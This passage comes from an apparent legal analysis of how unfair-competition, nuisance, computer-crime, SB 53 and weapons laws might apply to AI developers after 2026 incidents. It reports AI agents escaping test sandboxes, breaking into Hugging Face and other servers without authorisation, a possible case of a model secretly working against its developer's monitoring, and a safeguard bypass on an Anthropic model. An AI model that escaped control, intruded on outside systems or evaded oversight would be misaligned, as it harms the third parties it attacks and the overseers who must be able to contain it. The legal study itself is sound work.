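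The FTC did much worse when it had no break-in to point to. It sued D-Link, a maker of routers and internet-connected cameras, over flaws that it said attackers could easily exploit. In *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc* (2017), Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California dismissed the unfairness claim because the complaint showed "a mere possibility of injury at best." The FTC said the flaws had existed since 2011 but had not identified anyone whose data or camera an intruder had reached.

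Donato let the FTC try again and suggested a better argument, that people who pay for a secure device and get an insecure one have lost something, and that the loss could be substantial across many buyers. This argument would have tied the unfairness claim to D-Link's advertising. The case later ended without a finding of liability, according to *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems*, published by the Cause of Action Institute, which represented D-Link.

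*D-Link* is a bigger problem for the nonprofits than for California. The state is suing over an attack with a known victim. The nonprofits also cite real intrusions, but the harm they most want to prevent is a catastrophe caused by a more advanced system, and that hasn't happened.

### Pricing a precaution

An invented example shows how the cost-benefit analysis might work. Suppose a developer plans to spend two weeks testing whether its agents can break into computers. It could pay $3 million for constant monitoring by staff who can stop the test. The monitoring would also delay its next model by several days, which would deprive customers of $5 million in benefits. Without monitoring, there is a 4% chance that the agents will escape and attack other companies, causing an average loss of $400 million. Monitoring would reduce that chance to 1%.

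Monitoring therefore cuts the expected loss by $12 million, from $16 million to $4 million. It costs $8 million, so the benefits of skipping it don't outweigh the injury. The developer's $3 million counts in full only if customers would pay it through higher prices, because the benefits that matter under section 45(n) are those to consumers and competition, not the seller's profit.

The answer can change easily:

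| Version of the example | Expected loss prevented | Cost of monitoring | Does the harm of skipping it outweigh the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $12 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Escape is half as likely, with or without monitoring | $6 million | $8 million | No |
| An earlier escape shows that the chance is really 20%, or 5% with monitoring | $60 million | $8 million | Yes |
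| Only a quarter of the loss falls on consumers | $3 million | $8 million | No |

The third version shows why warnings matter. A developer might reasonably skip an expensive precaution before its first incident but act unfairly by skipping it afterwards, even though the precaution costs the same.

A plaintiff also has to choose the right precaution to argue for. Restoring the safeguards that OpenAI had weakened might have ruined its test, and a court should count that as a loss because the public benefits when a model's dangers are discovered before release. Watching the agents more closely would have sacrificed much less of that benefit, so it is a better precaution for California to emphasize.

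#### When nobody knows the probability

The example is simple because it gives the chance of escape as 4%. If monitoring prevents three-quarters of escapes, it pays for itself only when the chance of escape without it is above about 2.7%. One expert might testify that the chance is 1% and another that it is 10%, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between them.

In *International Harvester*, the FTC said that it would use the best indirect evidence when a danger has no track record, but that it couldn't base a usable rule on a risk without some measure of its probability. Developers have some indirect evidence. OpenAI's comparison of models with and without the software around ChatGPT suggests that a laboratory can measure how often its agents attack infrastructure. California alleges more than 80 losses of control, but that figure would be more informative if the state also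 knew how many tests OpenAI had run, just as the FTC could compare its 12 accidents with 1.3 million tractors.

Catastrophes make the problem worse. Suppose the invented test also carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Preventing three-quarters of that risk would be worth $7.5 million, nearly enough to pay for the monitoring by itself. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the same reduction would be worth only $75,000. A court could not determine from existing data which probability is closer to the truth.

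The statute's wording may also exclude small probabilities altogether, because few people would call a 4% chance "likely." In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patient data, the FTC said a large enough potential injury could make up for a low probability. Later that year, a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, put the FTC's order on hold and doubted that "likely" could cover a low probability. It eventually threw out the order for a different reason, so the question remains unsettled. After an incident, a plaintiff can avoid the question by relying on the injury the practice has already caused.

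#### When the victims are not customers

Outsiders can meet the avoidability requirement more easily than customers can, since they never had a choice. It is harder to show that they are the "consumers" whom section 45(n) protects. In *International Harvester*, the FTC said that its job is to keep markets free so that consumers can make their own decisions, and that it does not ordinarily try to dictate social outcomes. Stopping one company's software from attacking another company seems to be a social outcome of this kind.

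Still, the FTC has protected people who bought nothing from the defendant. It once acted against a company that gave away razor blades in a way that could have let small children get them. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an unfairness ruling against a website that let fraudsters create checks drawn on other people's bank accounts. Many of the victims had never used the site.

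An AI agent that emptied people's bank accounts would fit *Neovi* well. The Hugging Face attack fits less well because the immediate victim was a technology company. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in some cases, but it would probably do better to identify individuals who keep data or projects on Hugging Face and show how the attack hurt them. Otherwise the case could resemble the last version of the invented example, where most of the damage is real but doesn't count as consumer injury.

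### California's competing tests

California's courts haven't settled on one test for whether a practice is unfair to consumers. The state's supreme court acknowledged this in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), and lower courts have used at least three approaches.

Under the balancing test, a judge weighs the gravity of the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct, and considers the defendant's reasons and motives. This is probably the best test for California's case against OpenAI, because the harm to Hugging Face can count whether or not Hugging Face is a consumer, and the state doesn't have to prove separately that the harm was unavoidable. But judges with different views of AI could reach different results on the same facts.

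The tethering test is stricter, requiring the plaintiff to connect the unfairness to a policy that appears in a constitution, statute or regulation. After an attack by an AI agent, a plaintiff might point to California's law against unauthorized computer access, or to SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk. Unlike borrowing, tethering relies on the policy behind a law, so the plaintiff needn't prove a breach of the law. That could help a plaintiff who can't prove the mental element of a computer crime.

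A third group of decisions, beginning with *Camacho v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (2006), uses the federal test. Developers would generally prefer this test because it makes the plaintiff prove that the harm was unavoidable.

Much of this confusion goes back to *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court tried to define "unfair" more precisely. As the California Court of Appeal explained in *Beverage v. Apple, Inc* (2024), *Cel-Tech* held that judges may not apply "their own notions of the day" about fairness. They also can't punish conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted, a limit lawyers call a safe harbor.

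OpenAI could argue that SB 53 creates a safe harbor, because the statute requires developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't specify how to build a sandbox. *Cel-Tech* makes that argument difficult. The defendant in that case argued that its conduct had to be fair because a detailed statute on the subject didn't prohibit it. The court disagreed, holding that a law doesn't approve a practice merely by not prohibiting it.

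### Whether cutting safety harms competition

*Cel-Tech* was a dispute between businesses. L.A. Cellular, one of only two companies licensed to provide cellular service in Los Angeles, sold phones below cost to attract subscribers. It recovered the loss from those subscribers, each worth an estimated $1,500 to it. Shops that could sell phones but not service couldn't do the same. The California Supreme Court found that L.A. Cellular had not broken the state's law on below-cost sales, which applies only to a company that intends to injure competitors or destroy competition. But it held that the strategy might still be unfair under the UCL.

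The court said that in a suit between competitors, conduct is unfair if it threatens to become an antitrust violation, has effects comparable to one, or otherwise significantly threatens or harms competition. Kramer (1999), writing in a bar association magazine, called this an entirely new definition. The court limited it to suits between competitors, so the court didn't decide which test applies when the plaintiff is a consumer or the attorney general, who is neither a consumer nor a competitor.

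A careful AI developer could try to use this definition against a careless one. By skipping precautions, the careless company releases its models sooner and spends less on each, so its advantage comes from exposing other people to danger, not from making a better product. If cautious rivals lose customers, they may have to lower their own standards to survive. *Cel-Tech* seems helpful because the careful developer wouldn't have to prove that the careless company wanted to hurt it.

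But an injury to a competitor does not necessarily harm competition. Faster releases and lower prices are intended results of competition, even when a company achieves them by neglecting safety. L.A. Cellular also had a license that the phone shops could not get, whereas any AI developer can cut its safety budget. Because several companies are competing for the lead in AI, a plaintiff would struggle to show that one company's careless testing had reduced competition. The worst result of such a race is more danger, which the consumer tests address more directly.

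Developers could also cite *Beverage* in their defense. Apple had removed Fortnite from its App Store after the game's maker, Epic Games, told Apple it planned to take payments directly. Players sued, claiming that the removal was unfair. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of their case, relying on an antitrust rule that lets a company acting alone choose whom to do business with. A developer could argue that it too acted alone. A rival would reply that no antitrust rule entitles a company to test dangerous software carelessly. That reply seems sound, but the rival would still have to prove harm to competition.

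### The FTC's reversal on Rytr

Before the incidents of 2026, the FTC had become more skeptical of unfairness claims against AI companies. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of offering a tool that could produce large numbers of false customer reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. In December 2025, after a change of leadership, the FTC canceled the settlement order, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported.

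The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal and political reasons. The original complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one. The FTC concluded that the complaint hadn't shown any likely injury, let alone a substantial one. It also found that the earlier commissioners had failed to weigh the tool's benefits. They had said it had little or no legitimate use, although their own complaint described a service that helped people draft reviews quickly.

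The political reason was President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to look for past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation." The FTC decided that an order with no legal violation behind it was such a burden. It repeated a warning from Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and since become chairman, that the theory used against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

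This reasoning will help developers when someone misuses a model. A chatbot that helps a criminal write a phishing email also helps millions of people write ordinary emails, and the FTC would now want evidence of actual or likely injury. The reasoning is less useful to OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's own agents broke into real servers during its own test, and no customer had misused a general-purpose tool.

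The Rytr decision doesn't bind courts or state attorneys general, although Florida's courts may give it weight. But it suggests that the current FTC would want to see a concrete injury and an honest account of what the precautions would cost before suing a developer.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC has since begun to look for that kind of evidence. According to CBS News, the agency's 2026 investigation covers the risks that AI companies' technology might pose to consumers. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. The FTC confirmed the investigation a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House.

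The FTC sent its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*, based on an unnamed source, that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards. They also asked for marketing materials and information on privacy policies, which suggests that the FTC is considering deception as well as unfairness. The FTC planned to send demands to other AI organizations later and to make top executives testify.

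The demands let the FTC gather evidence before deciding whether to sue, and don't mean that it has found a violation. The investigation is separate from one that the agency opened in September 2025 into chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. That inquiry covered seven companies, including OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*.

Since his Rytr dissent, Ferguson has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, Curi reports. He also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new group that Trump set up, which has told AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. These views are compatible with his dissent if he distinguishes between a tool that someone might misuse and a system that causes harm without a person directing it.

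Axios reported that the later demands for testimony went to people at other AI companies as well as to Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The documents could supply the most important evidence missing from an unfairness case. Public reports list escapes and attacks, but only the companies' records can show how many tests they ran without trouble and what it would have cost to monitor the rest.

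## The claim that unsafe development breaks other laws

An unfairness claim depends on weighing costs against harms, but a plaintiff can avoid that step by suing under the UCL over conduct that already breaks another law. Finding a law that fits is difficult because legislators wrote most of the candidates to address hackers, polluters or unlicensed therapists, not companies whose software does something nobody told it to do.

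### How borrowing works

The California Supreme Court explained borrowing in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998). A private company accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to minors, which is a crime under the state's Penal Code. The Penal Code gave private parties no right to sue over such sales, so the company sued under the UCL. The court allowed the suit because the company was enforcing the UCL, which provides its own right to sue.

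A plaintiff who borrows a law has to establish four things:

1. Another law forbids the conduct. It can be civil or criminal, and federal, state or local.
2. The conduct was a business act or practice. Courts read this broadly, and one act can be enough.
3. The defendant's conduct meets every element of the borrowed law, including any mental element. The plaintiff doesn't need a criminal conviction and has to prove the violation only to the civil standard.
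4. The UCL allows this plaintiff to sue. In 1998 almost anyone could. Since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice.

The third requirement causes the most trouble in AI cases. The tobacco law applies to a shop that should have realized its customer was a minor, so it covers careless sellers. Many criminal laws apply only to people who knew what they were doing, so they are much harder to use against a careless developer.

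### Where borrowing stops

A plaintiff can sometimes borrow a law even after legislators have taken away the right to sue under it. The federal Truth in Savings Act requires banks to disclose fees and interest to depositors. Congress let customers sue over violations but later repealed that right. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court still let customers borrow the act through the UCL because Congress had left room for state laws on the same subject. The court distinguished a law that merely gives nobody a right to sue from one that bars the suit.

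A plaintiff can't base a UCL claim on another law if that law actually bars the suit. California doesn't let private parties sue insurers under its Unfair Insurance Practices Act, and the court held in *Zhang* that they can't get around this by relabeling the same claim as a UCL case. Zhang's own suit could continue because she also accused her insurer of false advertising, which other laws forbid. In *Loeffler v. Target* (2014), the court rejected a suit by customers who said Target had wrongly charged sales tax on takeout coffee, because the tax code had its own procedure for such disputes. The California Consumer Privacy Act has the most explicit bar, a clause that prevents anyone from using it as the basis for a private suit under another law.

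Common-law rules are less dependable for this purpose. Some decisions include them among the laws a plaintiff can borrow, but courts have refused to treat a breach of contract alone as enough. A plaintiff would therefore be unwise to rely only on an allegation of negligence to show that a developer's testing was "unlawful."

### Chatbots and unlicensed psychotherapy

Several suits filed in 2025 show how far plaintiffs have stretched borrowing. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Most of their claims were the usual negligence and product defect claims, but they also used the UCL to borrow California's ban on practicing psychology without a license. Other families and users took the same approach in November.

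California defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship" to help people change troublesome feelings, attitudes or behavior. A chatbot that talks to a teenager about his despair every night, remembers what he said last week and suggests ways to cope is doing much of a therapist's work. The state licenses therapists so that it can check their training and remove the dangerous ones, and it can do neither with ChatGPT. The theory also largely avoids the problem of the mental element, because practicing without a license is illegal even if the practitioner means well and gives good advice.

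The main obstacle to this theory is the phrase "professional relationship." A friend, a priest or a self-help writer may use a therapist's techniques without a license, and OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is more like them than like a therapist. The theory would work better against a company that sells its app as a therapist.

OpenAI could also cite AB 489, a 2025 California statute that forbids AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The company might argue that legislators would have had less reason to pass it if every chatbot that discussed feelings was already breaking the law. That argument is not very strong, because AB 489 deals with false credentials, while the older law deals with the work itself.

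Whatever happens in those cases, this route is of little use against dangerous research, because California requires a license to practice psychology but not to train an AI model.

### How the nonprofits build their case

The four nonprofits suing the developers therefore need to find illegality somewhere else. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, their 63-page complaint relies on the UCL's bans on both unlawful and unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

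- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

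The nonprofits still have to connect each of these types of conduct to a law that forbids it. Press accounts identify one such law, public nuisance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a nuisance through past incidents and the potential for future harm. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. That wording closely follows California's definition of a nuisance.

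The nonprofits make two factual claims. The first is that the developers themselves expect their work to be extraordinarily dangerous. Platkin LLP quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The lawyers also cite a stock market filing from two days before the suit, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The second claim is that the companies neither understand their systems nor can reliably control them. The nonprofits cite the escapes and break-ins of 2026 as proof.

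The quotations would help show that the developers knew of a danger, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular practice is illegal. Amodei's 25% estimate covers everything that might go wrong with AI, including what other companies, governments and criminals might do, so a judge can't use it to work out the risk from one Anthropic test.

Hetzscholdt also objects that the nonprofits tend to treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Nobody can predict exactly how aircraft or medicines will behave either, but society allows them because people can test and monitor them. The nonprofits could reply that airlines and drug companies need a regulator's approval before they sell anything. That is a good argument for a new law, but it helps less in a case about existing ones, because aviation and drug statutes created those approval systems and no comparable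 statute covers AI models.

The five practices also differ a great deal in how easily they fit existing law. Hacking other people's computers resembles a familiar crime. Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence are a research method and a level of capability, and a company could in principle pursue either without hurting anyone. SB 53 regulates the developers of powerful models but doesn't ban such work. The attack on those two practices therefore depends very heavily on nuisance or on the ban on unfair practices. (Weapons statutes might also apply to some systems that pose catastrophic risks.)

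The nonprofits write that AI systems are "already autonomously breaking the law." That may be right in ordinary speech, but a model isn't a legal person, so the nonprofits have to show that a company broke the law.

### Public nuisance

Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that is "injurious to health", offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community, or "any considerable number of persons," at the same time, even if it hurts some of them more than others.

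Those words would cover much of modern life if read literally. The California Supreme Court narrowed them in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang that had taken over a San Jose neighborhood. The interference must be substantial, meaning normal people would find it seriously annoying or intolerable. It must also be unreasonable, which usually depends on whether the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

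#### California's claim against OpenAI

The California Attorney General can bring a nuisance claim directly, without relying on unfair competition law or showing that the state itself was injured. The caption of the state's complaint cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorized public officials abate (put an end to) a public nuisance.

The main problem with the public nuisance claim is that the harm must be public. A burglary is a crime against the owner of the house, and no one would normally call it a public nuisance. OpenAI can argue that the attack on Hugging Face was similarly a wrong against one company. The state answers that OpenAI's testing poses a "continuing threat" to any computer or network connected to the internet. It adds that governments, businesses and ordinary users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

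This argument depends on the other incidents, in which the state alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records. If so, OpenAI begins to look like a continuing danger to the public, even though each attack damaged only a particular target. The 80-odd alleged losses of control support the argument only where they threatened outsiders.

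OpenAI may also argue that there is no longer anything to abate. After Florida asked a court in September to restrict the company's work, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until they had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. California could reply that the pause is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it, and that pausing the training of new models doesn't make the testing of existing ones safe.

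#### The lead paint case

The best precedent for all the plaintiffs is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017). Ten Californian cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier, when the industry already knew it was dangerous to children. In 2014 a trial judge ordered three of the companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove the hazard from homes. The Court of Appeal upheld their liability for homes built before 1951 but reversed the judgment for newer homes, because it found too little evidence that the companies' promotion had led people to use lead paint inside them. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

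The paint makers argued that lead in a private bedroom can't violate a public right. The court disagreed, comparing housing to water and electricity as a resource that a community depends on. An AI plaintiff can make the same argument about the internet, and it may be stronger there because networked computers are connected to each other, unlike bedrooms.

The court also held that the companies could be liable for helping to create the hazard, even though they had long since lost control of the paint. The cities and counties had to show that the companies promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing that this use was dangerous. Making and selling the paint, or failing to warn about it, wasn't enough.

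Frontier developers have made that last element easier to prove than the paint companies did, because they have often described the dangers of their technology in public. But the lead was already on the walls of identifiable homes, and doctors could measure it in children's blood, while much of the danger from AI is a probability of future harm. A danger can count as a nuisance before it causes any harm, and the traditional example is storing explosives in the middle of a city. Everyone agrees on what explosives do, however, whereas the nonprofits would have to prove what AI systems that don't exist yet would do.

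#### The opioid case

Oklahoma's nuisance statute is about as broad as California's, but the state's Supreme Court read it much more narrowly in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). A trial judge had ordered the company to pay $465 million toward addressing the state's opioid crisis, after finding that its misleading marketing of painkillers was a public nuisance. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that nuisance law doesn't extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product.

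The court reasoned that people injured by a product have usually suffered a private wrong, not the loss of something the public shares. It also said that a manufacturer can't stop the nuisance, because it can't control what happens to its product after selling it, and that a company might remain liable forever for a product it sold generations ago. Finally, the court thought that elected officials, not judges, should decide how to deal with a complex social problem.

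A California court doesn't have to follow the Oklahoma decision, and *ConAgra* rejected some of the same arguments. But even a judge who preferred the Oklahoma decision could rule for California against OpenAI. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was running them on its own machines, in a test it could have stopped, and hadn't sold them to anyone. The case is therefore much more like the one about the polluting factory than the one about the pill.

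Florida's claim is easier to challenge. The Florida Attorney General wants to abate a "dangerous public nuisance" arising from ChatGPT, a lawful product, and from what it tells individual users. A Florida appeals court has also rejected a similar claim. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), it ruled against Miami-Dade County in a nuisance suit against gunmakers and accused the county of trying to regulate firearms through the courts.

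Unlike a gun or a pill, though, ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, and OpenAI can change how it answers everyone at any time. The objection about control would be much stronger if the defendant had released a model for people to download and run themselves.

#### Whether a private group can borrow nuisance law

The nonprofits face another difficulty, because section 3493 of the Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. Some private plaintiffs can probably meet that requirement. Michigan Public (2026) reports on five women and girls suing AI companies, including Stability AI, over image models that people allegedly used to turn the plaintiffs' childhood photos into sexual abuse material. Their claims include public nuisance, and their injuries are plainly different from any the general public has suffered.

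It is much harder to show that AI injures Public Citizen in a special way. Borrowing nuisance law through the UCL might solve this problem. Nuisance is a good candidate because it is in the Civil Code and maintaining a public nuisance is also a misdemeanor. The nonprofits could then argue, as in *Rose*, that the UCL supplies its own right to sue.

The developers' best reply is that "but not otherwise" in section 3493 is an actual bar, like the one in *Zhang*, so a private group can't use the UCL to avoid the special injury rule. The nonprofits might answer that the rule is unnecessary in UCL cases because Proposition 64 already keeps out plaintiffs with no stake in the dispute. The developers seem to have the stronger argument, since section 3493 is hard to read as anything but a limit on private suits. But the section covers actions "for a public nuisance", and a court could decide that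 a UCL case is a different kind of action.

### Computer crime

California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, seems to fit an AI agent that breaks into a server better. It is an offense to knowingly access a computer system and, without permission, copy its data. It is also an offense to access a system, or cause someone or something else to access it, "knowingly and without permission." An owner who suffers a loss can sue under section 502 itself, so Hugging Face wouldn't need the UCL. Other plaintiffs would have to bring a UCL claim based on the section 502 violation.

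The agents' behavior at Hugging Face matches most of this. But the plaintiff has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly," which is harder because no employee told the agents to break in.

One possible argument is that OpenAI knew whatever its agents knew. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and the agents seem to have pursued Hugging Face's systems deliberately. To accept this argument, a court would have to hold that software can "know" something in the sense that criminal law requires, and that a model resembles an employee. No established rule supports either holding.

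Since January 2026, another California statute, AB 316, has prevented developers from defending a civil case on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So OpenAI can't escape liability just by blaming its agents. But the plaintiff must still prove every element of the offense, including knowledge.

A plaintiff would do better to focus on what people at OpenAI knew. Under the Penal Code, a person acts "knowingly" if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't know the act is illegal. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. If the people running the tests knew that agents trained to break into computers were reaching the internet, and let them continue, perhaps they knowingly caused any access that followed.

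That argument is plausible, but knowing that an agent has reached the internet is different from knowing that it will enter a particular system without permission. OpenAI says its leaders missed the significance of the July 4 warning and that the company didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is an example of a stronger case. Power Ventures used automated software to collect data from Facebook, and continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures had violated section 502. Using software made no difference, because people at the company had chosen the target and knew that Facebook objected.

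A plaintiff could also allege willful blindness, which courts often treat as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring tools would count as willful blindness only if someone had left them off to avoid finding out. Forgetting to use them, or thinking them unnecessary, would be carelessness.

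The question is hardest when the company's knowledge is statistical. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tests a year and knows from experience that about one in 10,000 ends with an agent breaking into someone else's computer. It can be nearly certain that there will be around ten break-ins next year. It seems odd to say that the company doesn't know it will cause them.

However, a large trucking company can be just as certain that its drivers will injure somebody next year, and nobody accuses it of knowingly injuring them. Liability normally depends on whether each driver was careful. An AI company might deserve harsher treatment if the break-ins were easy to prevent, but that would be a complaint about carelessness, which section 502 doesn't punish.

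Section 502 is therefore probably a weak law to borrow for a claim over the July attack. Such a claim becomes stronger each time a developer repeats a test without closing a hole that an agent has already used.

### SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one of these laws that California wrote specifically for frontier developers. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using an exceptionally large amount of computation. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally.

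This last duty turns a developer's own promises into legal obligations. The statute doesn't require constant monitoring of agent tests, for example, but a company whose framework commits it to constant monitoring can break the law by turning it off. California alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. That allegation would fit this duty well if the state has read the framework correctly. The plaintiff wouldn't have to prove that any customer read the framework or that the developer meant to violate it.

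SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Good faith is no defense to an ordinary deception claim, so a plaintiff may prefer to bring one even when SB 53 applies.

The third main duty is to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

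The most promising category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It applies only if the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but reasonable judges could differ on whether it was also designed to elicit secret cooperation against OpenAI's own controls.

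#### Who can enforce it

A developer that violates SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a case brought "only by the Attorney General." The caption of California's complaint cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The attorney general could still base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53, and would have a reason to: SB 53 provides for penalties, and the UCL also lets a court order a company to change its practices.

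It is less clear whether anyone else can borrow it. A private plaintiff would point out that the word "only" applies to the penalty, which a private UCL plaintiff can't collect anyway. The UCL's remedies also add to those in other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. And California's legislators have shown in the privacy act that they can forbid borrowing when they want to.

Developers would answer that legislators had a good reason to give enforcement to one official. Safety frameworks are technical and full of judgment calls, and the threat of suits from dozens of groups would give developers even more reason to keep them vague. That worry is sensible, but *Rose* and *Stop Youth Addiction* both suggest that a court would want clearer statutory language before barring private suits. A private plaintiff might therefore be allowed to base an unfair competition claim on a breach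 of SB 53, but it would still have to show that it lost money or property because of the breach, and few outsiders lose money because a company skipped a step in its safety framework.

### Connecticut's explicit link

Legislators can avoid this uncertainty by explicitly linking the two laws. Connecticut did this in 2026 by making AI duties enforceable through its Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's general consumer protection law. With such a link, a plaintiff can rely on the breach of the duty and doesn't have to persuade a judge that the conduct was unfair in some broader sense.

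Legislators who write such a link can also decide who may sue. Connecticut's general act lets people sue if they have suffered an "ascertainable loss" of money or property. The state's data privacy law makes a violation an unfair trade practice but lets only the attorney general enforce it. California's legislators could have added a similar sentence to SB 53 to settle whether private groups could base unfair competition claims on violations of it.

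## The claim that weapons law covers dangerous AI models

Connecticut's approach requires legislators to write new AI duties. A plaintiff worried about the worst outcomes, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, might look instead to existing federal and California statutes that ban biological and chemical weapons and some kinds of help with making them. These statutes carry sentences of up to life in prison. If a developer's model fell under them, a plaintiff wouldn't have to identify a misleading marketing claim or weigh the cost of a precaution.

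### The theory at its strongest

Weapons law applies long before an attack. Developing or possessing a biological weapon is a crime even if nobody uses it, because banning only its use would be too late to protect victims. In 1999 Congress also made it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. Such help is worth restricting because very few people both want to kill thousands and have the skill to do it.

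A capable model could supply the skill because, unlike a textbook, it can find a user's mistake and suggest what to try next. If a developer's own tests show that beginners do much better with its model than without it, and the company sells access anyway, it is selling something close to the expert help that weapons law tries to keep from attackers. The company also runs the model on its own servers, so it could refuse any request, which a textbook publisher can't do.

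The argument about cyberattacks is different because an AI agent can carry out the whole attack itself, from finding an unknown flaw to writing code that exploits it and breaking into a server. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

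Most people who have made this argument were discussing export controls. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that a frontier model is exactly the kind of "dual-use capability" (useful to both civilians and armed forces) that those controls are meant to govern. Campaigners have made a looser version of the argument. Public Citizen announced the nonprofits' suit with a headline about systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks", and the nonprofits' lawyers at Platkin LLP quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the risk of misuse "related to cybersecurity and biorisk".

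None of the main suits is known to plead a weapons statute. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute. Florida's ten counts include consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and nuisance claims, according to National Law Review's *Now Everyone Is Holding the Grenade* (2026). Bot Mutiny's account of the nonprofits' complaint mentions public nuisance but no weapons law.

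California has come closer in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, in which the Attorney General and the San Francisco city attorney used the UCL to sue people who allegedly distributed computer code for 3D-printing firearms. The case is a useful comparison because the defendants allegedly supplied information, not guns. But a file for printing a gun part has one obvious use, and California has laws aimed specifically at such files, while it has no similar ban on AI models.

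### What the weapons statutes forbid

To show that a developer broke one of these laws, a plaintiff must prove that the case involves the thing the law controls, that the developer committed the forbidden act, and that it did so with the required mental state. With a general-purpose model, the plaintiff could prove the act under some of these laws, but under every one of them the controlled thing, the mental state or both would be missing.

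| Statute | Object | Forbidden act | Mental element | Fit with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 175 | Biological agents, toxins and delivery systems | Developing, possessing or transferring them for use as a weapon; assisting a foreign state or organization to do so | Knowledge | A model isn't a biological agent. Its help to a terrorist group could be assistance, if the developer knew. |
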